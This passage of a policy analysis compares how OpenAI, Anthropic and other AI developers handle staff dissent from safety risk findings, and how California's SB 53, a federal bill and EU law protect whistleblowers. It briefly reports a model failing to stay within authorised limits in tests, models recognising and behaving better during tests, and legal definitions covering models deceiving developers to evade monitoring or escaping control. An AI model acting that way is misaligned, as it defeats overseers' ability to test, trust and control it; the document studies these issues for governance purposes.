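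Even if OpenAI is right about all three researchers, colleagues who don't know what the breach was can't tell how to avoid it. The easiest precaution is to talk less to outside evaluators. Wang later said she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

By late October OpenAI was describing a "pattern of misconduct" but still had not given details. It had also announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. This counts against Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to drop METR, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

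### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he knew how the company turned staff findings into published conclusions about risk.

His essay is mainly about culture. He thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and that its people were too confident of solving problems as they came up. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that AI developers "need to run like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", by which he means with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience in aircraft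 or reactor safety.

He also wanted new science to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable systems. The nuclear comparison is limited here because extra safety layers work best when engineers know how each one could fail, and Robinson said in an interview that researchers don't yet know how to make a model reliably do what people want. The NRC had a smaller version of this problem because its rule on steam generator tubes relied on an untested assumption.

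OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to Mint. These measures are for controlling models, whereas Robinson had mostly criticised the people and the pace. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique correct and agreed that the AI field hadn't adopted enough safety engineering from other fields.

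Mowshowitz admired the essay but thought that even the culture Robinson wanted would be inadequate for systems smarter than people. A nuclear-style culture also doesn't guarantee that managers listen, as Millstone's engineers found. But Robinson was an insider with no reputation for extreme views and had written the company's own account of its risks, so his judgment that the process lacked care deserves considerable weight, though it is less useful for deciding whether any particular finding was wrong.

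### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour came a few days before the dismissals. In late September 2026, the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its leading model. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

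This was an expensive decision for a company in close competition with Anthropic and Google, and it shows that internal findings can stop a release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of one type in August while it strengthened its safeguards. Robinson's picture of a company sprinting between launches therefore needs some qualification, though both decisions came after the Hugging Face break-in, when another incident would have been particularly damaging.

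The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is less reassuring for an engineer who disagrees with the official finding. OpenAI's leaders acted on a bad test result, whereas this engineer would have to persuade them that the tests missed something despite a good result. Nothing OpenAI has said about the shelving indicates that a dissenting employee changed the finding, although someone may have done so in private. The company could show that its channel works by publishing how many safety concerns reached the Safety Advisory Group and how often the group changed its conclusion.

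A severe finding doesn't always prevent a release either. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had rated Critical and built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. Restricted access may well be the right choice for such a tool, but an employee could accept the Critical rating and still think the vetting or the safeguards too weak. That employee would have to take the objection through the same Compliance review.

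## Anthropic's noncompliance reports and staff views in its risk assessments

Anthropic staff can report breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the company promises to investigate. Employees who think Anthropic followed the RSP but still underestimated a risk can comment on the draft risk report, and the company promises to pass their comments to its leaders.

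### How an employee reports a breach

Anthropic set up an anonymous reporting process in 2024 but kept the policy behind it private until December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it was the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. AIWI itself, however, had been campaigning for publication since July.

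AIWI called the policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles illegal conduct and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published. Anthropic wrote the RSP policy for employees and board members, but AIWI thought research partners and outside evaluators could probably use it too. That would be useful because an outside tester may be the first to notice that the company skipped a step.

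Reports go through NAVEX, an outside platform that lets people file them anonymously. Under the December 2025 policy, they went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the RSP. The RSO at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders.

When Sam McCandlish was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one employee publicly explained how he would file a noncompliance report. He said he would actually just post his concern in a company chat channel, where he was confident colleagues would welcome it. For a formal report, he would search the company's internal links for the two-page policy and follow its link to the outside platform. There he would describe the problem, attach any documents and receive a random password. The link also works from personal devices and for former employees.

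He could use the password to log in later and answer questions without giving his name. He accepted that if colleagues could guess who had filed a report, Anthropic could do little for that person beyond promising not to retaliate.

Others in the discussion asked where staff could take a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The alternative to the RSO at that time was the board, where Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, was the director responsible for such reports. The employee was comfortable with this but said he would suggest adding another director. Under the December 2025 policy, reports about the RSO's own conduct still went to the president.

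Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. Anthropic (2026) lists three changes: more reporting channels, a way to ask informally about a possible violation, and alignment with version 3.0 of the RSP, which was a complete rewrite. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, also sets minimum rules for the reporting process.

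| | December 2025 policy | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees and board members, probably also research partners and outside evaluators | The RSP guarantees the process to staff |
| Who receives a report | The RSO | A choice that includes the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO |
| A report about the RSO | Goes to the president | Goes to at least one board member |
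| Informal questions | No separate route | A separate route |

The new rule on complaints about the RSO is only a modest improvement, because the president sits on the board and could still be the director who receives them. The informal route may help more people, because filing a formal report means accusing someone of breaking a rule, which is a big step for an employee who only wants to know what a sentence in the RSP means.

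Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any problem it confirms and document the findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm, which makes it harder for one officer to hide a complaint. If the company confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. The RSP does not entitle the reporter to a written answer or an appeal.

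It does promise protection from retaliation, and it rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The December policy described internal reports about the RSP as legally protected, and AIWI asked what the legal basis was. This is a fair question, because the RSP is voluntary and Anthropic deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents.

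AIWI also warned about retaliation against internal reporters, citing figures from the US financial regulator. About 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had told their employer first, but people who did so made up 95% of the documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison. If the groups were the same, internal reporters would suffer retaliation about six times as often as people who went straight to the regulator.

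### Whether a mistaken risk finding counts

A report that "the risk figure is wrong" does not qualify on its own. A breach means that Anthropic failed to do something the RSP requires, and the RSP requires the company to assess risks, explain its reasoning and publish the result. It could hardly require the result to be correct. Some complaints are clearly breaches under version 3.4, and others are harder to classify:

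| Complaint | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has published no risk report for seven months | Yes, one is due every three to six months |
| Nobody asked staff for feedback on the draft | Yes |
| Only 150 employees received the unredacted report | Yes, the minimum is 200 |
| Anthropic missed a goal in its published safety roadmap | No, unless it fails to report this |
| The tests were too easy | Arguable, since Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating risks |
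| The tests were sound, but the risk is 5% and not 0.1% | No |

An engineer who thinks the tests were too easy would therefore have to argue about what "significant effort" means. The RSO decides how to interpret the RSP and, together with the chief executive, approves each risk report. If the engineer files with the RSO, the person who approved the finding would decide whether the work behind it was good enough. Filing with the other executive avoids part of this problem, but the RSO would still interpret the policy.

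Earlier versions of the RSP were more specific, which made it easier to show a breach. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had changed its tests of how well models work autonomously without updating the policy, which the wording arguably required.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
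- It had not designed the tests in one area to show that a model was safe by the required margin, a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It attributes the findings to its own review and mentions no report from an employee.

The omitted techniques are the most relevant to a dissenter. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated the model, but an engineer who noticed the omission and disagreed could at least have reported it as a breach of the rules and made the company investigate.

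That same month Anthropic replaced several of the specific requirements with general ones. Tests now had to match the effort the company would expect from attackers, rather than use a fixed amount of computing power. Anthropic had good reasons for the change, because specific methods had gone out of date and the three-month deadline had made teams test often when they could have been improving the tests. In version 3.4 the company says it still cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold. But employees can report fewer disagreements as breaches when the RSP leaves more to judgment.

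About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic has followed the RSP's main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it would not detect a wrong conclusion in a properly prepared risk report.

### Staff estimates and the research threshold

Anthropic has sometimes asked its staff to estimate what its tests might be missing. When it tested its Claude 3 models in 2024, teams estimated the chance that the model would cross a warning line after three more months of work on drawing out its abilities. The warning lines were set below the danger thresholds, and crossing one would have triggered a pause until the company had better safeguards or new tests. The teams put the chance at roughly 30% for autonomy, 30% for at least one of the lines on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks.

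An employee who contributed to the estimates later said that readers were putting too much confidence in the 30%. His answer reflected uncertainty about which tests the company would use next time, while some colleagues may have been thinking of the current tests. The published figure may therefore have combined answers to different questions, and two people who gave different numbers might have agreed completely about the model.

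He also argued that such an estimate shouldn't trigger a pause, because this would distort the answers. He was probably right. If everyone knows that an estimate of 40% would pause the project, someone whose real estimate is 40% has a reason to write 35%. But managers can easily ignore an estimate that triggers nothing, so the company still needs some way to make them respond to a worrying one.

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If it had, the RSP at that time would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and required assessments that were "more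 subjective than we would like".

The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, because employees who thought the model had crossed the threshold got much of what a higher finding would have required without having to win the argument. But a report takes fairly little work, and a company will be much less willing to act on a minority view when doing so means delaying a release.

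Version 3.0 of the RSP replaced the old framework two weeks later. The research threshold in version 3.4 is much higher. One way to reach it is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. An employee who thinks a model can do a junior researcher's job can no longer argue on that basis that it has crossed a threshold, although Anthropic says adding earlier thresholds may be sensible. Anthropic's risk reports must cover dangerous misalignment regardless of the research threshold.

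The other way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, two such gains happen in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company compares the actual pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

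Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the speed of progress, because two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain. But the overall pace is the same as before, so it does not reach the threshold. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026, reasoning that the trend might well continue steadily instead of accelerating.

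Employees could object to this in at least two ways. Some might accept the definition but think the company has misjudged how fast progress is going, which a reviewer could check against measurements. Others might accept all the numbers but think the definition misses the danger of depending so heavily on AI, a disagreement that no measurement would settle.

### How staff comments reach a risk report

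The RSP sets out how staff comments enter a risk report. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. The company then asks for internal feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually asks trusted outsiders as well. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the RSO, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint most of the directors.

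This resembles the NRC's non-concurrence process in one useful way: employees can object before the finding is final. It also gets objections to the top. If the assessor who put the risk at 5% wrote a comment about the test temperature, the chief executive, the RSO and eventually the board should all receive it, whatever the drafters thought of it.

Anthropic may use staff feedback to improve a risk report, but nobody has to answer the feedback or explain why a comment was rejected, and no independent panel examines it. Anthropic also doesn't promise to publish the feedback or say how many staff disagreed. It says it intends its reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", so an employee could reasonably argue that a report which left out a serious internal disagreement was not candid. But an intention to be candid is hard to enforce through a noncompliance report.

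The board normally receives the feedback after the chief executive and the RSO have decided. But the board and the trust must approve the risk report themselves when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already create. In those cases, a director can read an employee's objection while it might still change the decision.

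Employees who disagree with the risk analysis of a new model may have to wait months to comment through the RSP's feedback procedure, while customers are already using the model. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and does not tie them to releases. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the RSP sets out the feedback procedure only for the regular reports.

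To make a good comment, an employee also needs to see the evidence. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full risk reports. Version 3.4 requires only that at least 200 employees receive them, while the others get copies with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, particularly as the company grows. An engineer outside that group may lack the detail that would prove or disprove their objection. Anthropic's staff still have much better access than OpenAI's, who can request only a summary.

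Each risk report must also discuss whether certain decisions to deploy models internally between reports still appear reasonable given new information. This could show that someone who objected at the time was right. The review would be more useful if the company also had to compare each decision with the objections staff raised, because it would then learn which kinds of internal warning deserve more attention.

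### When an outsider has to review the finding

Outside reviewers of a risk report get a much stronger right to disagree than employees do. Under the RSP, they must say whether they dispute any of the report's key claims and why. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Anthropic can withhold parts of the report from them only when it must do so to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

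Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there, and the trust must approve them. By these standards, they are more independent than many NRC panels, whose members work for the same agency as the people they are checking. The RSP also says reviewers should know how safety tests can mislead.

However, Anthropic is required to send the reviewers only the risk report, not the internal feedback. An outside expert could spend a month looking for a weakness that an employee had already described in a comment. Sending the feedback with the report, with names removed if necessary, would take almost no effort and would let someone independent read the staff's objections.

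Outside review is also mandatory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the requirement does not apply, so an employee who disputes that finding cannot rely on the check most likely to catch the mistake.

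Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and the internal feedback it receives might give it a reason to do so. Anthropic also says it is working towards regular outside reviews, which it describes as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for them. Serious disagreement among staff who had read the full report would be a better trigger for outside review, because it would not depend on the finding in dispute.

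The RSP does let employees influence the other condition. Anthropic expects those who have read the unredacted report to speak up if they think the public version leaves out too much. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that it does, so an employee needs to persuade only one of them. Employees have no similar way to challenge the finding about the threshold.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

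Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, was a researcher working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He had joined from OpenAI four months earlier. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still had equity in OpenAI, which he also criticised.

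Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which cites his interview with The Wall Street Journal. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him calling Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" in a comparison with OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners or skip steps in their oversight in the future.

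He did not say in his resignation posts, or in the interviews reported by Axios and The Irish Times, whether he had first used any of Anthropic's internal channels. A noncompliance report would probably not have helped him, since he did not allege a breach of the RSP. He told reporters that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until it "snapped".

Coxon disagreed mainly with the reasoning behind the RSP, in which Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He considered this an arrogant gamble that a private company should not take. He thought it would require extraordinary confidence that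 there was no better option, and he believed US AI companies could agree to slow down together.

An independent technical panel could not have resolved all of this, because much of it depends on what competitors and governments would do. But the RSP requires Anthropic to explain its reasoning when it relies on marginal risk, and to discuss how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. An employee with Coxon's views could challenge those claims in feedback on a risk report, and the board and the trust would receive the objection before deciding whether to approve the report.

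One of his concerns was narrower and easier to test. He told Axios that models' awareness of being tested had become "just a daily fact" of the work. If a model behaves better during tests than in real use, a good test result could make it look safer than it is. Without settling whether Anthropic should be building such models at all, reviewers could check how often a model recognised the tests behind a finding and whether it behaved differently when it did.

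*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly, according to the Irish Times. Fortune (2026) reports that two current employees, including Evan Hubinger, publicly confirmed some of what the researcher had said.

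## Laws on reporting AI risk, and the policies of other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of their own rules on raising concerns and can change them, but California's SB 53 sets a minimum that they can't remove. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It protects certain staff who report a danger, even if no rule was broken, so an employee whose only complaint is that a risk estimate is too low has some chance of qualifying for protection.

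### Whom SB 53 protects

The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

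The new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include losing control of a model, if this results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A tester who measures whether models can help build weapons clearly qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's older whistleblower law, but the new protection for reporting dangers that break no rule doesn't cover them.

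Under SB 53, the employee can take the information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR, so the law leaves the same gap as OpenAI's policy does for staff who talk to outside evaluators.

### A tester who thinks the estimate is too low

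To qualify, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. Either the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

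- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a company's safety tester disagrees with its published finding that a new model has a 0.1% chance of contributing to such an incident this year. How well SB 53 protects the tester depends on what exactly the tester claims:

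| The tester's claim | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its safety framework requires | Yes, at a large developer |
| The chance is 5%, not 0.1% | Probably |
| The chance is 0.3%, not 0.1% | Doubtful |
| The tests were too easy to show either way | Doubtful, unless the framework promised better ones |
| The model will help with thousands of small thefts worth $2 billion in total | Not as a catastrophic risk, because the harm must come from one incident |

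The law sets no minimum probability, but most people would call a 5% chance of mass deaths substantial. The tester needs reasonable cause to believe the figure, not proof, and the wording doesn't exclude dangers that the company has already assessed and dismissed. This improves on a policy that covers only noncompliance.

A tester who thinks the tests were too easy is in a weaker position, though this may be the more common complaint. That tester knows the evidence is poor but may not know that the model is dangerous. A court might accept that releasing a powerful model after a bad test is itself a danger, but the word "specific" makes this harder to argue.

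The tester could also try to show that the company violated SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake about a risk figure doesn't violate it. But once the tester has shown managers in writing that the test software was faulty, the company would find it harder to argue that repeating the 0.1% figure was reasonable.

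State law also requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, which was previously only a matter of company policy. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. It also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make them hard to violate.

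### The internal process and the remedies

Every large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The standard for these reports is lower, requiring only a good-faith belief. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. To do this without knowing the reporter's name, it needs something like Anthropic's password system.

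SB 53 requires the company to give its officers and directors the reports and the responses to them at least once a quarter, although anyone accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report about themselves. This makes it hard for one manager to keep the tester's argument from the directors. But nothing in SB 53 delays the model's release, so it could be on sale for weeks before the directors read the objection.

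The monthly updates required by SB 53 stop a company from ignoring a report, but it could comply by writing "we are looking into it" for three months and then "we disagree". The law gives the tester a right to raise the question, but it doesn't require an independent reviewer, written reasons or an appeal.

The protection against retaliation is stronger. An employee who sues has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. In the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, for example, the company might have to bring evidence of the "breach of trust" to court if the three researchers were covered employees and had reported a qualifying danger, though it can decline to describe the breach in public.

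A judge can also grant temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding. An appeal doesn't suspend that relief. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

SB 53 offers no financial reward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends one, along with anonymity, protection, advice for people considering a report, and enough staff. Its cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. They involve people who blew the whistle, so they are weaker evidence of what would persuade those who stay silent. Rewards would probably also do little for the tester with the 5% estimate, because they are usually paid out of the penalty for a violation, and a mistaken estimate may not lead to a penalty.

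From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary, without names, of the employee reports the office has reviewed. This should give outsiders some idea of how often staff take their concerns to the state. The summary won't include reports that stay inside a company, and the reports it summarizes are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Congress and other states

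A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect a wider group of employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, presents the bill as a response to restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements, which were also the main complaint in the 2024 right-to-warn letter.

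The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former AI workers, whatever their job, so Coxon would have qualified. They could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, violations of federal law, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. The last category fits a disputed estimate fairly well, since a company that puts a 5% risk at 0.1% will probably respond too weakly. The employee would still need to believe that the danger was substantial and specific, so the tester with a complaint about easy tests would have much the same problem as in California.

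LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a bill that would let workers take their concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and would let victims of retaliation get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill would not require companies to set up a channel or reply to concerns. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to support the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. LegisLetter showed no further action on the bill by June 2026, more than a year after the Senate referred it to that committee.

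New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that protect employees in any industry, including AI engineers who don't work on risk, if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in both states were considering bills that would require frontier developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. New York's bill, the RAISE Act, contained no separate whistleblower protection when the legislature passed it that month.

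Congress could also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on many state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation for a single national policy. If Congress passed a broad override without the protections in Grassley's bill, testers in California would lose the monthly updates and the right to report a danger under SB 53. They would probably keep their rights under older employment laws, which were not written for AI.

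### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act extended a general law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this protection.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a confidential online reporting tool in November 2025. For the first eight months, the directive did not protect people who used the tool to report breaches of the AI Act, unless their report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety.

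The directive protects people who report a breach of EU law and had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. Reporting a danger is not enough on its own, but the definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to test models with methods that reflect the state of the art. The tester who thinks the tests were too easy therefore has a good argument in Europe, because outdated tests could themselves be a breach. The tester who accepts the tests but would put the risk at 5% has a weaker argument there than under California's SB 53.

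EU law also comes closer to requiring an answer. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The feedback must say what the company has done or plans to do, and why. An employee could at least see whether the company had understood their argument, although nobody independent has to check the company's reasons. If the company takes no appropriate action, the employee can go to the authorities and, if they also fail to act, to the public.

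It is less clear how much the directive helps an engineer in San Francisco, because it works through the national laws of EU member states. An American company's staff in Dublin or Paris are much better placed to use it.

Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter describes signs of a healthy risk culture. Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year, and does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about a model's systemic risks. This last sign covers risks as well as breaches, so it would suit the tester with the 5% estimate. But these are all examples, and a signatory could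 promote a healthy culture in other ways.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What other developers promise in their frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the French nonprofit SaferAI, compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it didn't mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. For the governance criteria, one researcher assigned the first scores and two others checked them for consistency.

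Two of the criteria are useful for comparing dissent channels. "Speak-up culture" requires clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to letting staff speak up about noncompliance. The other is whether the company has people who can advise and challenge management on decisions about risk, which is closer to what a dissenter needs.

| Company | Speak-up culture | People who can challenge management |
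|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 25% |
| G42 | 90% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% |
| xAI | 75% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 50% |
| Meta | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% |

The two columns are largely unrelated. Microsoft lets staff raise concerns about its framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but the researchers found nobody in the framework whose role was to challenge management. NVIDIA barely mentions reporting, but its risk staff interview engineering teams about early warning signs and possible threats. An NVIDIA engineer might explain a disputed estimate in one of those interviews without filing anything.

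G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises anonymous reporting and a prompt response to reports of noncompliance. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42's high scores may be deserved, but they are weaker evidence than high scores from a rater that had no part in the drafting.

xAI promises to protect staff who report noncompliance, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It also says it may survey employees for their views on important future developments in AI. That could bring out minority estimates before a decision, if the company did it and kept the individual answers.

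But xAI's record gives some reason for caution. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cybersecurity tests. The final version, published that August, left those thresholds out. After that, an xAI employee who thought Grok 4 was too capable to release without stronger safeguards would have had no published number to cite.

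Google DeepMind's framework names several bodies that take part in decisions about risk, including a safety council for advanced AI. It does not explain how an employee who disagreed with one of their findings could have the objection considered.

### No published policy and no policy

A score of 0% for speaking up means only that the framework does not mention the subject. Stelling and colleagues did not assess internal practices or other company documents. For example, they marked OpenAI down for not committing to non-retaliation, although OpenAI had banned retaliation in its separate concerns policy since October 2024.

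Google and Meta also publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and tell staff how to report misconduct, but the codes don't specify who would examine a technical objection to a risk finding.

Both companies easily meet SB 53's revenue test and have very probably trained models above its computing threshold, so they must now run an anonymous reporting process for covered employees. The law requires them to tell those employees about their rights every year or post a notice at work, but not to publish the procedure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google DeepMind's process sends a technical concern to an expert or to a lawyer.

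Some companies had not published a framework when SaferAI made its assessment. Six of them, including the French developer Mistral, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. Staff at these companies may have internal channels, but the ratings don't show whether they do.

### What the overall grades measure

Overall safety ratings are a poor guide to how a company treats dissent. In SaferAI's system, speaking up counts for about 0.8% of the total score, because it is a third of the culture score, which is a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that raised its speak-up score from 0% to 90% would gain only 0.75 percentage points overall. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's rating is based on version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

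The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, uses a broader range of evidence, including technical research and published test results. The July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* urged Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI's. Anthropic published its partial policy that December. The December edition still found major gaps among the lower-ranked companies, including xAI and Meta, and gave whistleblowing policies as an example. xAI could have such a gap and still score 75% from SaferAI, because a company can promise protection in its framework without publishing the procedure staff would use.

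Anthropic also led the next edition, in July 2026, with a C+ and a score of 2.66, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Its December score was 2.67. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. These grades cover so many subjects that a company could improve its dissent channel considerably without changing its rank.

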